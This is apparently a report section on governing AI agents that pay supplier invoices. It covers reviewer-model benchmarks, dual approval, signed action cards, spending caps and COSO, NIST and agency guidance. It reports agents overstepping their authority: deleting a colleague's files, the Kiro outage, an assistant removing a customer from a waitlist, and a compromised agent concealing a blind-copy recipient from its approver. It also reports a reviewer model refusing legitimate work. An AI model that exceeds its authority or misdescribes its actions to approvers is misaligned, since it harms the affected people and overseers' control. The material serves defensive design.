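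Independent researchers found much higher miss rates when they deliberately made users' instructions vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, in which the user's goal is clear but the request leaves open how far the agent may go. Claude Code's auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. This was partly because auto mode lets the agent edit project files without review, so the reviewer never received 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Of the actions it did receive, the reviewer missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

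In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). They then added a sentence to each request saying what the agent was allowed to touch and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Missed during the original tasks | Missed on a repeat, same requests | Missed with the limits stated |
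|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 93% | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 80% | 20% |

The added sentence helped because 132 of the 143 actions that went too far broke a rule that wasn't in the request or anything the agent had read. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves. A person who knew only what the request said might well approve too. Stating the limits also reduced the share of legitimate actions that reviewers wrongly blocked, from 10–42% to 2–3%.

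Stronger models did not solve the problem of missed actions. With a stronger model, Codex's reviewer missed 82 of 84 actions, up from 77, and Qwen Code's missed 26 of 35, up from 25. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and the product treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code also blocked far more legitimate work with the stronger model.

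Even when told the limits, a reviewer may lack the facts to apply them. A command to cancel a job might contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the result of an earlier search. In a common test procedure with several models, stating the limits reduced misses from 58% to 9%, and adding those earlier results reduced misses to 2%. But such results can contain planted instructions, so Anthropic withholds them from its reviewer. A company has to weigh that risk against the risk of more misses. The finance system could avoid both by giving the reviewer facts such as an invoice's status directly, without the invoice's text.

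A reviewer may also notice that an action breaks a limit and approve it anyway. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of the 84 actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of those, usually because it judged the possible harm to be small.

The agents themselves benefited most from clear limits. When Yang and colleagues repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents proposed an action that broke a limit. However, the researchers took the wording from the benchmark's answer key, so it was always complete and correct. Nobody was trying to deceive the agents, either. Real instructions are seldom that complete, and reviewers can't enforce limits they haven't been given.

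Anthropic had outside companies test the reviewer with deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied attacks designed to get past it, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. That result is weak evidence of how well the reviewer works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without a reviewer.

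### When a second model makes the same mistake

A second model reviewer may not catch the first one's mistakes, because models learn from similar material and tend to fail on the same cases. If each model misses 10% of bad actions and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 1%, but the figure is higher when they fail on the same cases.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote had no way to identify which model was right.

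*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent opinions a panel of models provides. Its nine judges came from seven model families, and together they were worth about 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. If every pair of n judges has errors with the same correlation ρ, the number of independent votes is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For nine judges to be worth 2.25 votes, the correlation ρ would have to be 0.375. Under the formula, adding more judges at that correlation would help little, because even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than 2.7 votes.

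The same correlation gives a rough idea of what a second reviewer would add. If each misses a share p of bad actions, then

share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad actions (p) and their errors have a correlation of 0.375 (ρ), each would miss 100 out of 1,000 bad actions, and 44 would get past both. If their errors were unrelated, 10 would get past both. These figures are illustrative because the correlation comes from judging sentences, not payments.

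A second model from another vendor may still make the same mistakes as the first. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) found that models from different vendors also share errors when they judge agents' actions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of more than 350 models, in which the larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that mixing model families lowers the correlation but leaves cases in which both models accept a false claim and reject the true one. Comparing the models' answers cannot reveal these mistakes, because the answers agree.

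### What hospitals learned from double-checks

Hospitals have decades of experience with second approvals. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) is based on observers who watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses:

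| What happened when the rules required a double-check | Doses |
|---|---|
| The second nurse checked independently | 36 (1.0%) |
| The first nurse shared information that could influence the second | 3,296 (92.5%) |
| The check was incomplete or did not happen | 231 (6.5%) |

The observers found no significant link between these required checks and fewer errors. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Nurses also double-checked 416 doses voluntarily, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those. The nurses may have chosen moments when a check was useful, or nurses who ask for a check may be more careful anyway.

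The study is often relevant to approvals at work because almost everyone followed the rule, so an auditor looking for signatures would have found very little wrong. It mainly shows that a second person adds little after hearing the first person's answer. It included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking works.

Other hospital evidence is mixed. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, describe earlier reviews that found too little evidence to say whether double-checks reduce errors. They also explain that checks can fail when each nurse relies on the other or when a junior nurse hesitates to question a senior one. In the *Opioid Room of Horrors* simulation, staff completed a median of one out of seven items in a double-check. By contrast, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors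 on medication errors* linked double-checking with lower odds that a medication error was harmful. That audit compared errors with one another, so it can't show how many errors double-checks prevented.

A supervisor who receives the agent's summary is in much the same position as the second nurse. The agent has already concluded that the invoice is valid, and the quickest response is to agree.

### What each reviewer can be relied on for

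The company should use ordinary code to enforce exact limits, such as the list of invoices due, but code can't catch a danger that nobody wrote a rule for. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* reports a miss rate of 52.9% for one set of handwritten rules.

A model is a better choice than a person for checking a long stream of varied actions for recognisable dangers, such as mass deletion or sending confidential files outside the company. It can keep up with the agent, and its catch rate doesn't fall as the session goes on. It is unreliable at judging whether an action is permitted when the limits haven't been stated. The company also should not treat agreement between two models as two independent opinions.

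People are unreliable at spotting a rare bad request in a long run of similar ones, and a supervisor who approved hundreds of payments a day would probably do little better than Anthropic's testers. Some evidence suggests that people do better when the decisions are few and substantial. Users reject many plans, practitioners say they look harder at deletions, and nurses' voluntary checks were associated with fewer errors. None of this proves that people decide correctly in those cases.

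The stronger argument for a human reviewer is that people know things nobody has written down. The supervisor may remember that a supplier is in dispute, or that a director promised to delay a payment. Yang and colleagues did not test whether people would catch the actions that models missed for lack of such knowledge. The payables company could test this with its own supervisor by planting a few bad payments among the real requests and setting the finance system to block the planted ones.

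## Designing dual approval for agent actions

In December 2025, a 13-hour outage interrupted Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending. The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's own programming agent, had caused it. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". By this account, AWS treated the agent as an extension of its operator, with the same permissions, and the engineer did not need a second person's approval, which the company would normally require.

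Amazon replied that a misconfigured role caused the outage, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything.

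Both sides agree that the access was too broad. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, though The Stack noted that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents. Kiro's default prompt would not have counted as peer review, because the engineer who set the task would presumably have answered it.

Separately, Amazon's shopping site suffered four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour outage that locked shoppers out of checkout, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Early reports blamed AI-written code. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved such code and that in the only one involving an AI tool, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* relayed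 a report that experienced staff would now have to review AI-assisted changes, but Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement for junior and mid-level engineers.

If Amazon's account of the March incident is right, a rule that covered only agents' actions would not have applied to it, because a person acted on the advice. An approval rule based on what an action does, whoever carries it out, is safer.

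### What counts as a second approval

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) defines dual authorization in control AC-3(2). To reduce the risk from insiders, two authorised people must approve any command or other action that the organisation has put under this control before the system carries it out. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and advises organisations to consider the risks of dual authorization where public safety may need an immediate response. For system changes, the two people should also have the expertise to judge whether a change is correct, according to a copy of the catalogue's *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*.

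An operator confirming their own agent's request does not meet this definition, because the operator and the agent count as one person when the threat is a dishonest operator.

A supervisor's approval adds a second person only if the analyst has also considered the payment. An analyst who tells an agent to clear the queue may never have looked at a particular $45,000 invoice, so the supervisor may be the first person to consider it. The company should have the analyst confirm each payment above $10,000 individually before it goes to the supervisor.

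### From request to execution

1. Choose the actions. They should include actions that nobody can reverse, actions above a set value, and actions that take a running total above a set value. Changes to the list of approved bank accounts belong here too. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets banks skip a security check on payments to a customer's trusted payees, but not when the customer changes the list.
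2. Choose an approver who did not set the task and does not direct or configure the agent. The request should reach them by a route the agent can't use. In AlpacaX's *The approver’s guide*, the documentation for an access control product, nobody can approve a request through the channel that made it. The product immediately approves a person's request for their own session, except when the requester is an AI agent.
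3. Show the effect instead of the command. The supervisor should see "$45,000 to an account added yesterday and never paid before", written by the finance system from its own records.
4. Bind the approval to that exact action, with an expiry time.
5. Execute only the approved action, and only once.
6. Make refusal easy. Refusing should take one click, and silence should count as a refusal. The supervisor should not have to write a justification that approval would not have required.

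The third step matters because the agent may describe its action wrongly. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. An attacker controls the agent, which adds a blind copy to an outside address and leaves it out of the description. When the researchers showed this request to 15 language models acting as approvers, all 15 approved it based on the agent's description, but refused when they instead saw a card that a separate program had produced from the actual call and that named both recipients in its title.

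Across 23 attacks, the card raised the share that the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without those refusals, the figure would have been about 2%. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar card for web browsers. Attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without that card, depending on the model, and never with it, while agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks. Neither experiment used human approvers, so the cards might help a supervisor much less.

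The card should probably leave out the agent's own explanation. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who believed whatever the agent wrote. A false explanation got 54% of attacks past this approver, whether or not the card was also shown. Removing the explanation cut the figure to 5%. The 15 models did equally well with and without the explanation, but a supervisor in a hurry may be more like the simulated approver.

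### Binding an approval to an action

A one-time code that confirms the supervisor's identity does not identify what the supervisor approved, so someone could use it for a different payment. European payment rules require the code to be specific to the amount and the payee, and any change to either makes it invalid. Kodathala and colleagues extend this to every detail of an action:

fingerprint = hash(action, all its details, operator, agent, expiry time)

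A hash function turns a description of any length into a short string, or fingerprint, that in practice changes whenever any detail does. In their system, the approver's phone signs a value computed from this fingerprint, the approval number and a random value used once. A gateway on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach keeps a copy of the action. When the agent returns with the approval number, the gateway executes its own copy and marks the approval as used. If the agent sends different details, nothing happens.

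Common toolkits for building agents often don't ensure that the action that runs is the one that was approved. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test this in eight approval mechanisms. In four, someone could change the action after it was approved. Three prevented such changes, and one did so only partly. By the researchers' reading, none of the toolkits produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft rather than a standard, proposes a format for such a record.

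An auditor can check that each approval is bound to one specific payment by using a copy of the payment system that moves no money. The auditor gets approval for a payment, changes the amount and submits it, then submits an approved payment twice. The system should reject the altered payment and the duplicate.

An approval can also become outdated while the action stays the same. For example, a supervisor might approve a payment at 11 a.m. for release at 4 p.m., but the supplier goes on hold at 2 p.m. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) propose recording the facts behind each approval and checking them again just before execution. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, 15 approvals later became invalid. The system stopped 14 of those actions and had to compensate for the other, which had already taken effect. The researchers wrote the cases themselves,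 so the replay doesn't show how often approvals lapse in practice.

### Approving a payment, a batch, a plan or a policy

| What the supervisor approves | What can change before execution | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| One payment | The invoice's status or the supplier's bank details | Check both again at release |
| A batch of 300 payments | Single lines, even if the total stays the same | A fingerprint that covers every line |
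| A plan to pay this week's approved invoices | Which invoices qualify, and how the agent carries out the plan | A fixed list, a cap on the total and an expiry time |
| A policy change, such as a higher approval threshold | Every later payment that the policy affects | An end date, and a review of what the new policy let through |

For a batch, the European rules tie the code to the total amount and the named payees. If the company owes one supplier $9,000 and another $1,000, someone could still swap the amounts without changing the total or the payees. A fingerprint of every line prevents this, but it does not mean that anyone has read the lines. A supervisor who approves 300 payments in two minutes spends 0.4 seconds on each. It makes more sense to show the supervisor the total and the exceptions, such as new accounts and unusual amounts.

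A plan is easier to read than a series of single actions, and users of Claude Code reject plans far more often, but the agent fills in the details later. Kodathala and colleagues let an approver allow similar actions in advance. The recipients and accounts stay fixed, the amount may vary up to a cap, and the permission has a maximum number of uses, a maximum total and an expiry time. In their simulation, a fairly attentive approver did better with this option, and the success rate of attacks that redirected a later action fell from 20% to zero. With a careless approver, attack success rose from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered the actions that followed. The payables company could let approval of a plan cover routine payments and still send each large payment to the supervisor.

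For a policy change such as a new approval threshold, the finance system could list which of last month's payments would have gone out without approval under the new policy. The supervisor can judge that list more easily than a number in a settings file.

### What one supervisor can review

Suppose a proper review takes two minutes and the supervisor does nothing else for eight hours:

480 minutes ÷ 2 = 240 payments a day

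240 ÷ 5,000 = 4.8% of the queue

At that pace, reviewing the whole queue would take almost 21 working days. If each review took 6.4 minutes, as the hospital double-checks did, the supervisor would manage 75 a day. The supervisor's attention may also flag before the day ends, so 240 reviews a day is best treated as an upper limit.

The existing rule does not help the company choose which 240 to review, because every invoice in the queue is within the analyst's $10,000 limit. A better guide is the expected loss:

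expected loss = chance that the payment is wrong × amount × share that the company could not recover

Suppose, as before, that the company would recover three-quarters of a mistaken payment to a known account and nothing from a new one. An $8,000 payment to a known account puts $2,000 at risk, while a $3,000 payment to a new account puts $3,000 at risk. The smaller payment should come first even if both are equally likely to be wrong, and payments to new accounts are probably wrong more often.

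About $1 million of the queue would go to new or recently changed accounts. At $2,000 each, that is 500 payments, more than twice what the supervisor can review in a day. But much of the risk lies in the account itself, so the supervisor can check each account once. If the 500 payments go to 150 accounts, a day's reviews might look like this:

| What the supervisor reviews | Reviews |
|---|---|
| New or changed accounts, once each, before the first payment | 150 |
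| Payments to known accounts that are unusually large for the supplier | 60 |
| A random sample of the rest | 30 |

Two minutes is enough to review a change to a supplier's account details only if someone else has already called the supplier on a number that was on file before the change and attached the result.

The company uses the random sample to estimate how many wrong payments the other two rules miss. If 1% of the remaining payments are wrong, a sample of 30 has a 26% chance of including at least one wrong payment (1 − 0.99³⁰). Over 20 days of sampling, the chance is more than 99%. No person individually checks the other 4,410 payments before they go out, so the company depends on its invoice list, caps and automatic checks for those.

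### Catching split payments

A threshold for single payments encourages people to split them. An agent, or the analyst directing it, could split a $45,000 payment into five payments of $9,000, none of which would need the supervisor's approval.

Limiting the running total prevents a large payment from being split into smaller ones to avoid approval. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, splitting always succeeded when the system checked only individual payments, and never when it also limited the total. By default, their system requires a new approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes, and permission given in advance does not count. European rules similarly let banks skip the security check on online payments of up to €30 only while the total since the last check is no more than €100, or the number of payments no more than five.

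The payables company could hold a payment of amount v to an account if

total paid to that account since its last review + v > $10,000

The first $9,000 payment would go out. The second would bring the total to $18,000, so the finance system would hold it and show the supervisor both payments together.

This rule could trigger up to about 1,000 reviews for the $10 million queue if it applied to every account. Known suppliers therefore need a higher limit, perhaps based on what the company normally pays them in a month. A fraudster could also spread the five payments over five new accounts, but reviewing each new account before its first payment should catch that. The total, like the caps, has to cover all of the analyst's agents.

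### Whether a model can be the second approver

The main reason to use a model is that it can review the whole queue. It is also cheap. Kodathala and colleagues paid $8.48 for more than 6,000 decisions.

But AC-3(2) calls for two individuals, and a model can't be held responsible for a decision. Kodathala and colleagues report that Microsoft's published design for approving agents' actions does not accept a model's output as a human approval. The models in their experiment also had an easier job than a payables supervisor, because they could compare each action with the user's stated task. That comparison wouldn't catch a dishonest analyst who asks for a fraudulent payment, because the payment would match the task. Even with the card, the models missed 12% of the attacks that swapped a visible detail, because some replacement values looked plausible. A model may also miss the same problems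 as the paying agent, and whoever configures it can influence every decision it makes.

The company can get most of the benefit by letting a model refuse payments or refer them to the supervisor. Where the rules require two people, the model's approval would not replace the supervisor's. For routine payments that no person would otherwise review, the model can be the only reviewer.

A person should remain the second approver for:

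- the first payment to a new or changed bank account;
- payments above $10,000, including split ones;
- changes to thresholds, to the agent's instructions or to the list of approvers;
- deletion of records or backups;
- emergency access.

The approvers in these cases are people because they can be held accountable for the decision, may know things that no record contains, and do not take direction from the analyst. They may not catch more errors than a model would.

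### A multi-party approval service in use

AWS sells a service called Multi-party approval, which protects a fixed list of operations, including some on isolated backups. AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* describes the process:

1. Someone requests a protected operation. AWS first checks that they have permission to perform it, then puts it on hold.
2. The approvers receive an email with a link to a separate portal. There they see who is asking, the operation, the time, the account and region, and the requester's comments.
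3. Each approver accepts or rejects the request.
4. Once enough have accepted, AWS executes the operation automatically, provided the requester still has permission.

AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* adds that a request expires after 24 hours and that silence counts as rejection. An administrator needs the team's approval to change the team or its threshold. A team has between three and 20 approvers, and at least two must agree, according to AWS's instructions for protecting backups.

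In early 2026, AWS made two changes that address weaknesses any approval system may have. An administrator who controls logins could reset an approver's password and vote in their name, so AWS (2026) now emails the approver a one-time code for each vote. An approver who lets an agent read their inbox would weaken this protection. Approvers also leave or stop responding. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) describes test requests that show who is still reachable.

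A company that lets agents make requests should treat the comments field as the agent's own description, which may be wrong. It should also check whether requesters can vote on their own requests. If they can, a minimum of two approvals guarantees approval from only one other person. The service cannot approve supplier payments, but the payables company could copy most of its rules.

### Emergency access

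Sometimes nobody can approve a payment in time. Suppose the electricity supplier will cut off the warehouse at 5 p.m. unless it receives $14,000, and the supervisor who must approve the payment is on a flight. Without a planned exception, someone will probably borrow the supervisor's password.

Control AC-3(10) in NIST's catalogue allows specified roles to override access controls under conditions the organisation has defined, with a record of each use. A related control, AC-2(2), has the system remove or disable emergency accounts automatically after a set time, so that removal doesn't depend on an administrator remembering. NIST distinguishes these from accounts of last resort, which stay available permanently for events such as a network failure. The company needs to keep a list of both kinds of account.

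For the payables company, emergency access could work like this:

1. The financial controller opens it for one named invoice and one bank account that the company has paid before. An agent cannot open it.
2. The system notifies a second senior person immediately.
3. The access ends after one payment or 30 minutes, whichever comes first.
4. On the next working day, someone who took no part compares the payment with the invoice and asks whether the emergency was real.

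Reviewing an emergency payment afterwards can't bring the money back, so these payments need their own limit. It also makes sense to exclude new bank accounts from emergency payments, because fraudsters often claim that a payment is urgent. A company can still require a second approval for some operations in an emergency. In the process AWS describes for restoring backups from a separate account after an attack on the main one, the approval team still has to agree.

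One person should be able to suspend an agent at any time, but two should have to agree to restart it. The company should also count how often it uses emergency access. If it does so most weeks, it probably has too few approvers, and appointing a deputy supervisor would help more than reviewing each exception.

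## Writing agent authority into the control framework and testing it

The payables company has now chosen an invoice list, caps, separate duties and rules for second approvals. These measures exist as settings in several systems and as knowledge held by a few people. To make them part of its internal control, the company has to decide who is responsible for each one, review them regularly, and keep evidence that they work.

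### Tool, user or outsourced service

Companies already have procedures for tools, users and outside suppliers, and could treat an agent as any of the three. The choice affects who is responsible for a wrong payment and what an auditor can examine.

| | Operator's tool | User with an accountable owner | Outsourced service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for a wrong payment | The analyst | The analyst for the task, the owner for the agent's permissions and settings | The company, which may have a claim against the supplier |
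| What an access review covers | The analyst's roles | The agent's own permissions and everyone who can direct it | The supplier's access and the terms of the contract |
| Main evidence | Log entries under the analyst's name | Log entries that identify both the analyst and the agent | The supplier's audit reports and notices of changes, plus the company's own checks |

A tool needs no entry of its own in an access review. Treating an AI agent as a tool is reasonable if it drafts emails for the analyst to read and send, but it is a poor fit if the agent releases payments. The annual review would show the analyst in the same role as last year, although the exposure has grown from $60,000 to $9.6 million. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated Kiro as a tool in this sense before the Cost Explorer outage.

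An agent treated as a user has its own account, permissions and log entries. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) favours this approach, advising developers to give each agent a distinct identity with its own keys. Shajari (2026) points out in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that employees often hold back from actions they have permission to take, because the action seems wrong in the circumstances or could get them fired. An agent can't be fired, and a company can't count on it to show the same judgement. A named owner therefore has to decide what the agent may do and answer for that decision.

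If the company rents its model, the supplier may change it at short notice, so the contract should require notice of changes. The company still can't hand over responsibility; GAO's Green Book holds managers responsible for work they assign to outside organisations. The payables company would do best to register the agent as a user and manage the model behind it as an outsourced service.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

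*Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (COSO, 2026) applies the 17 principles of COSO's internal control framework to generative AI, including agents. It appeared on 23 February, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. Two of its five authors, Eulerich and Wood, also wrote COSO's 2024 paper on software robots.

The guidance sorts AI systems into eight types by what they do, because product names change too quickly to be useful. One type is "workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution", in which agents carry out tasks of several steps with little human input. COSO gives the example of an agent that collects accounting data, reconciles it, assigns follow-up work, escalates exceptions and compiles the results for review. The payables agent fits this type, but it also fits "automated transaction processing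 and reconciliation", and the recommended controls differ:

| | Autonomous task execution | Automated transaction processing |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Work routed in a way that breaks separation of duties; unapproved changes to routing | Misclassified transactions; thresholds that creep upwards; the same person configuring and reviewing |
| Controls | A steward for each process; simulation of changes before use; approval of changes by several parties | Locked settings; approval of changes by several parties; reconciliations repeated by hand from time to time |
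| Measures | Overrides, escalations and separation-of-duties conflicts | Reversals, overrides and how long exceptions wait |

COSO's controls for autonomous tasks mostly concern work that reaches the wrong person. Its example is an audit file that an AI system sent to a junior employee because someone had tagged staff expertise incorrectly. A company that used only these controls for its payables agent would leave out the manual reconciliations, which could reveal wrong payments.

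COSO treats scale as one of five basic characteristics of generative AI. Automation can spread errors as easily as it spreads good work, so controls should stop small errors from becoming systemic. When choosing controls, managers should consider the effect of a possible error, how fast the harm can spread, and how hard it may be to detect. These correspond roughly to value per action, actions per hour and hours to stop in the exposure formula. However, the guidance doesn't explain how to calculate them or specify when a process is too fast for its controls, so the company has to set that limit itself.

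On separation of duties, COSO recommends that people who can configure an AI system's settings should not have authority to approve or review its output. One example describes an agent that reconciles accounts. It posts an entry automatically only if its confidence in the match is above a tested threshold and no policy exception applies. Everything else goes to a person. Changing the threshold requires:

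- approval by more than one party;
- a record of the evidence;
- a check of sample entries after the change;
- continued monitoring of the model's behaviour.

This would have caught the supervisor who raised the payables threshold and then approved the next day's batch. But the guidance doesn't define a "party", so the supervisor could count an agent they direct as the second one. The company should specify that both parties must be people.

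For financial reporting, COSO also distinguishes controls that rely on AI from those that do not. If an AI system matches entries to documents and a manager approves them using only its output, the company is relying on the AI. The company then needs to keep the prompt, the configuration, the model version, the reasons for any sampling, and a record of how exceptions were resolved. If the manager repeats the match on all or some of the items, the company isn't relying on the AI and may need less evidence. By this test, a supervisor who approves a payment from the agent's summary is relying on the agent, while one who works from the finance system's own records may not be.

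One suggestion deserves caution. COSO proposes cross-checking outputs across "independent models", but even models from different vendors tend to share errors.

COSO leaves ordinary separation of duties in finance systems to existing guidance. It recommends defining by role who may post transactions, and it warns that agents can create authorisation risks that make fraud easier. But it doesn't specify how to handle an agent that inherits a person's authority, including whether the agent may use its operator's credentials, whether the intersection rule should apply, and whether a reviewer should add together the permissions of all the agents one person directs. A company could assign owners, lock its thresholds and document every prompt, and still run the agent under the analyst's login.

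### Government guidance and commitments in 2026

Cybersecurity agencies have been more specific about permissions. On 1 May, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (CISA, 2026). They advise against ever giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, and say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

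An agent that can pay out $10 million in an afternoon is hard to describe as low-risk. The payables company could argue that its caps make the risk low, since they limit the loss from a mistake to about $60,000. Without the caps, it would be ignoring the advice. If it relies on this argument, it should write it down and have a named senior person accept the remaining risk.

The agencies describe a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation checks the agent's permissions only at first deployment. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted agent. In a second scenario, a customer-support agent keeps relying on permission checks made when it started, and an attacker reaches billing and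 refunds.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a register of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't listed. Agents should not be able to change their own permissions. Any further delegation should expire at a set time and leave a record of who delegated to whom.

They also recommend using separate agents to coordinate, read and act. Actions with moderate stakes would require several agents to agree, and those with high stakes would also require a person's agreement. Requiring agents to agree could catch some errors, but several agents under one operator still count as one person when the control is meant to prevent fraud.

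In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called for explicit limits on what agents may plan and do on their own, and for ways to interrupt them. In August, the agency discussed an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the booking system allowed (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and could not undo the removal. The loss was small, but a payables agent could similarly achieve its goal by harming someone outside the company.

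In the United States, NIST plans "overlays" that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. Two would cover systems with one agent and systems with several, but both are still proposals, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. Its October update mainly renamed the project. The only outline available, from January, covers predictive AI.

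SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to have minimum internal-control standards in place by 31 January 2027, a deadline set by the White House. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is a narrower purpose than the term "internal control" suggests. The announcement does not specify what the standards must contain. The six companies also agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

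These commitments concern AI developers and their models. They do not cover how a company should set permissions for an agent it uses. The payables company could still ask its model supplier what the auditor examined and whether the results cover the version it uses.

### Mapping the controls to NIST's catalogue

Until the agent overlays exist, a company can use SP 800-53, the catalogue the overlays will adapt. Its definition of least privilege already covers "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes a delegated agent well.

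| Control | What it covers | Evidence for the payables agent |
|---|---|---|
| AC-2, account management | Creating, reviewing and removing accounts | The register, compared with the agents that are running |
| AC-5, separation of duties | Duties that different individuals must perform | The number of people, not accounts, behind each payment |
| AC-6, least privilege | Only the access that assigned tasks need | The list of 300 invoices, and a rejected attempt to pay one that is not on it |
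| AU-3, content of audit records | What happened, when, where, with what result, and who was involved | A log entry that identifies the analyst and the agent |
| AU-6, review of audit records | Regular examination of the logs for signs of trouble | Investigated alerts and comparisons of payments with invoices |
| AU-9, protection of audit information | Preventing anyone from altering or deleting logs without authority | A log that neither the agent nor its operator can change |
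| AU-10, non-repudiation | Proof that a person, or a process acting for them, did something | The delegated token and the supervisor's signed approval |
| CM-3, configuration change control | Review and approval of changes | Approved versions of the instructions, thresholds and tools |

AC-5 refers to the duties of individuals, so an assessor misreads it by accepting two agent accounts as two parties when one individual directs both. AC-3(2) covers second approvals.

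None of the controls in the table limits the number, speed or total value of an agent's actions. The company can record its caps on these under AC-2(11), which lets an organisation set conditions on how an account may be used. It can record its limit on simultaneous agents under AC-10, which covers concurrent sessions. Both controls leave the organisation to choose the limits, so a company can map every control correctly without setting a cap.

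### Logs that lead back to a person

A log supports other controls by letting the company find out who caused an action, but it can fail in ways that are easy to miss. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an insider who asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The directorate and its partners recommend running agents where they cannot write to logs.

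The agencies also warn that agents' logs can become so long and repetitive that important events are hard to find. The same prompt can lead to different actions each time, so an investigator may be unable to reproduce an error by running the task again. The company therefore has to capture the evidence when the action happens.

The company could keep two linked records for the payables agent. The finance system itself would write a short entry for each payment, listing the operator, agent, invoice, account, amount, approver (if any) and result. A longer record of each run would contain what COSO recommends for investigating important AI processes, including prompts, outputs, the model version, settings and tools used. An auditor could start from the short entries and open the longer record only when something looked wrong.

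The longer record may contain bank details or confidential contracts, so it needs its own access rules and a deletion date. Otherwise, the company could protect supplier records from the agent but then copy them into a log that many finance staff can read.

### What surveys say about current practice

Few organisations seem to have reached this stage. Deloitte, which promotes its own framework for AI governance, reports that 25% have fully implemented an AI governance programme and 21% have a mature governance model for autonomous agents. It took the two figures from different sources, so the gap between them means little. Similarly, fewer than a quarter of respondents to Syskit's survey reported a formal policy on agents' access.

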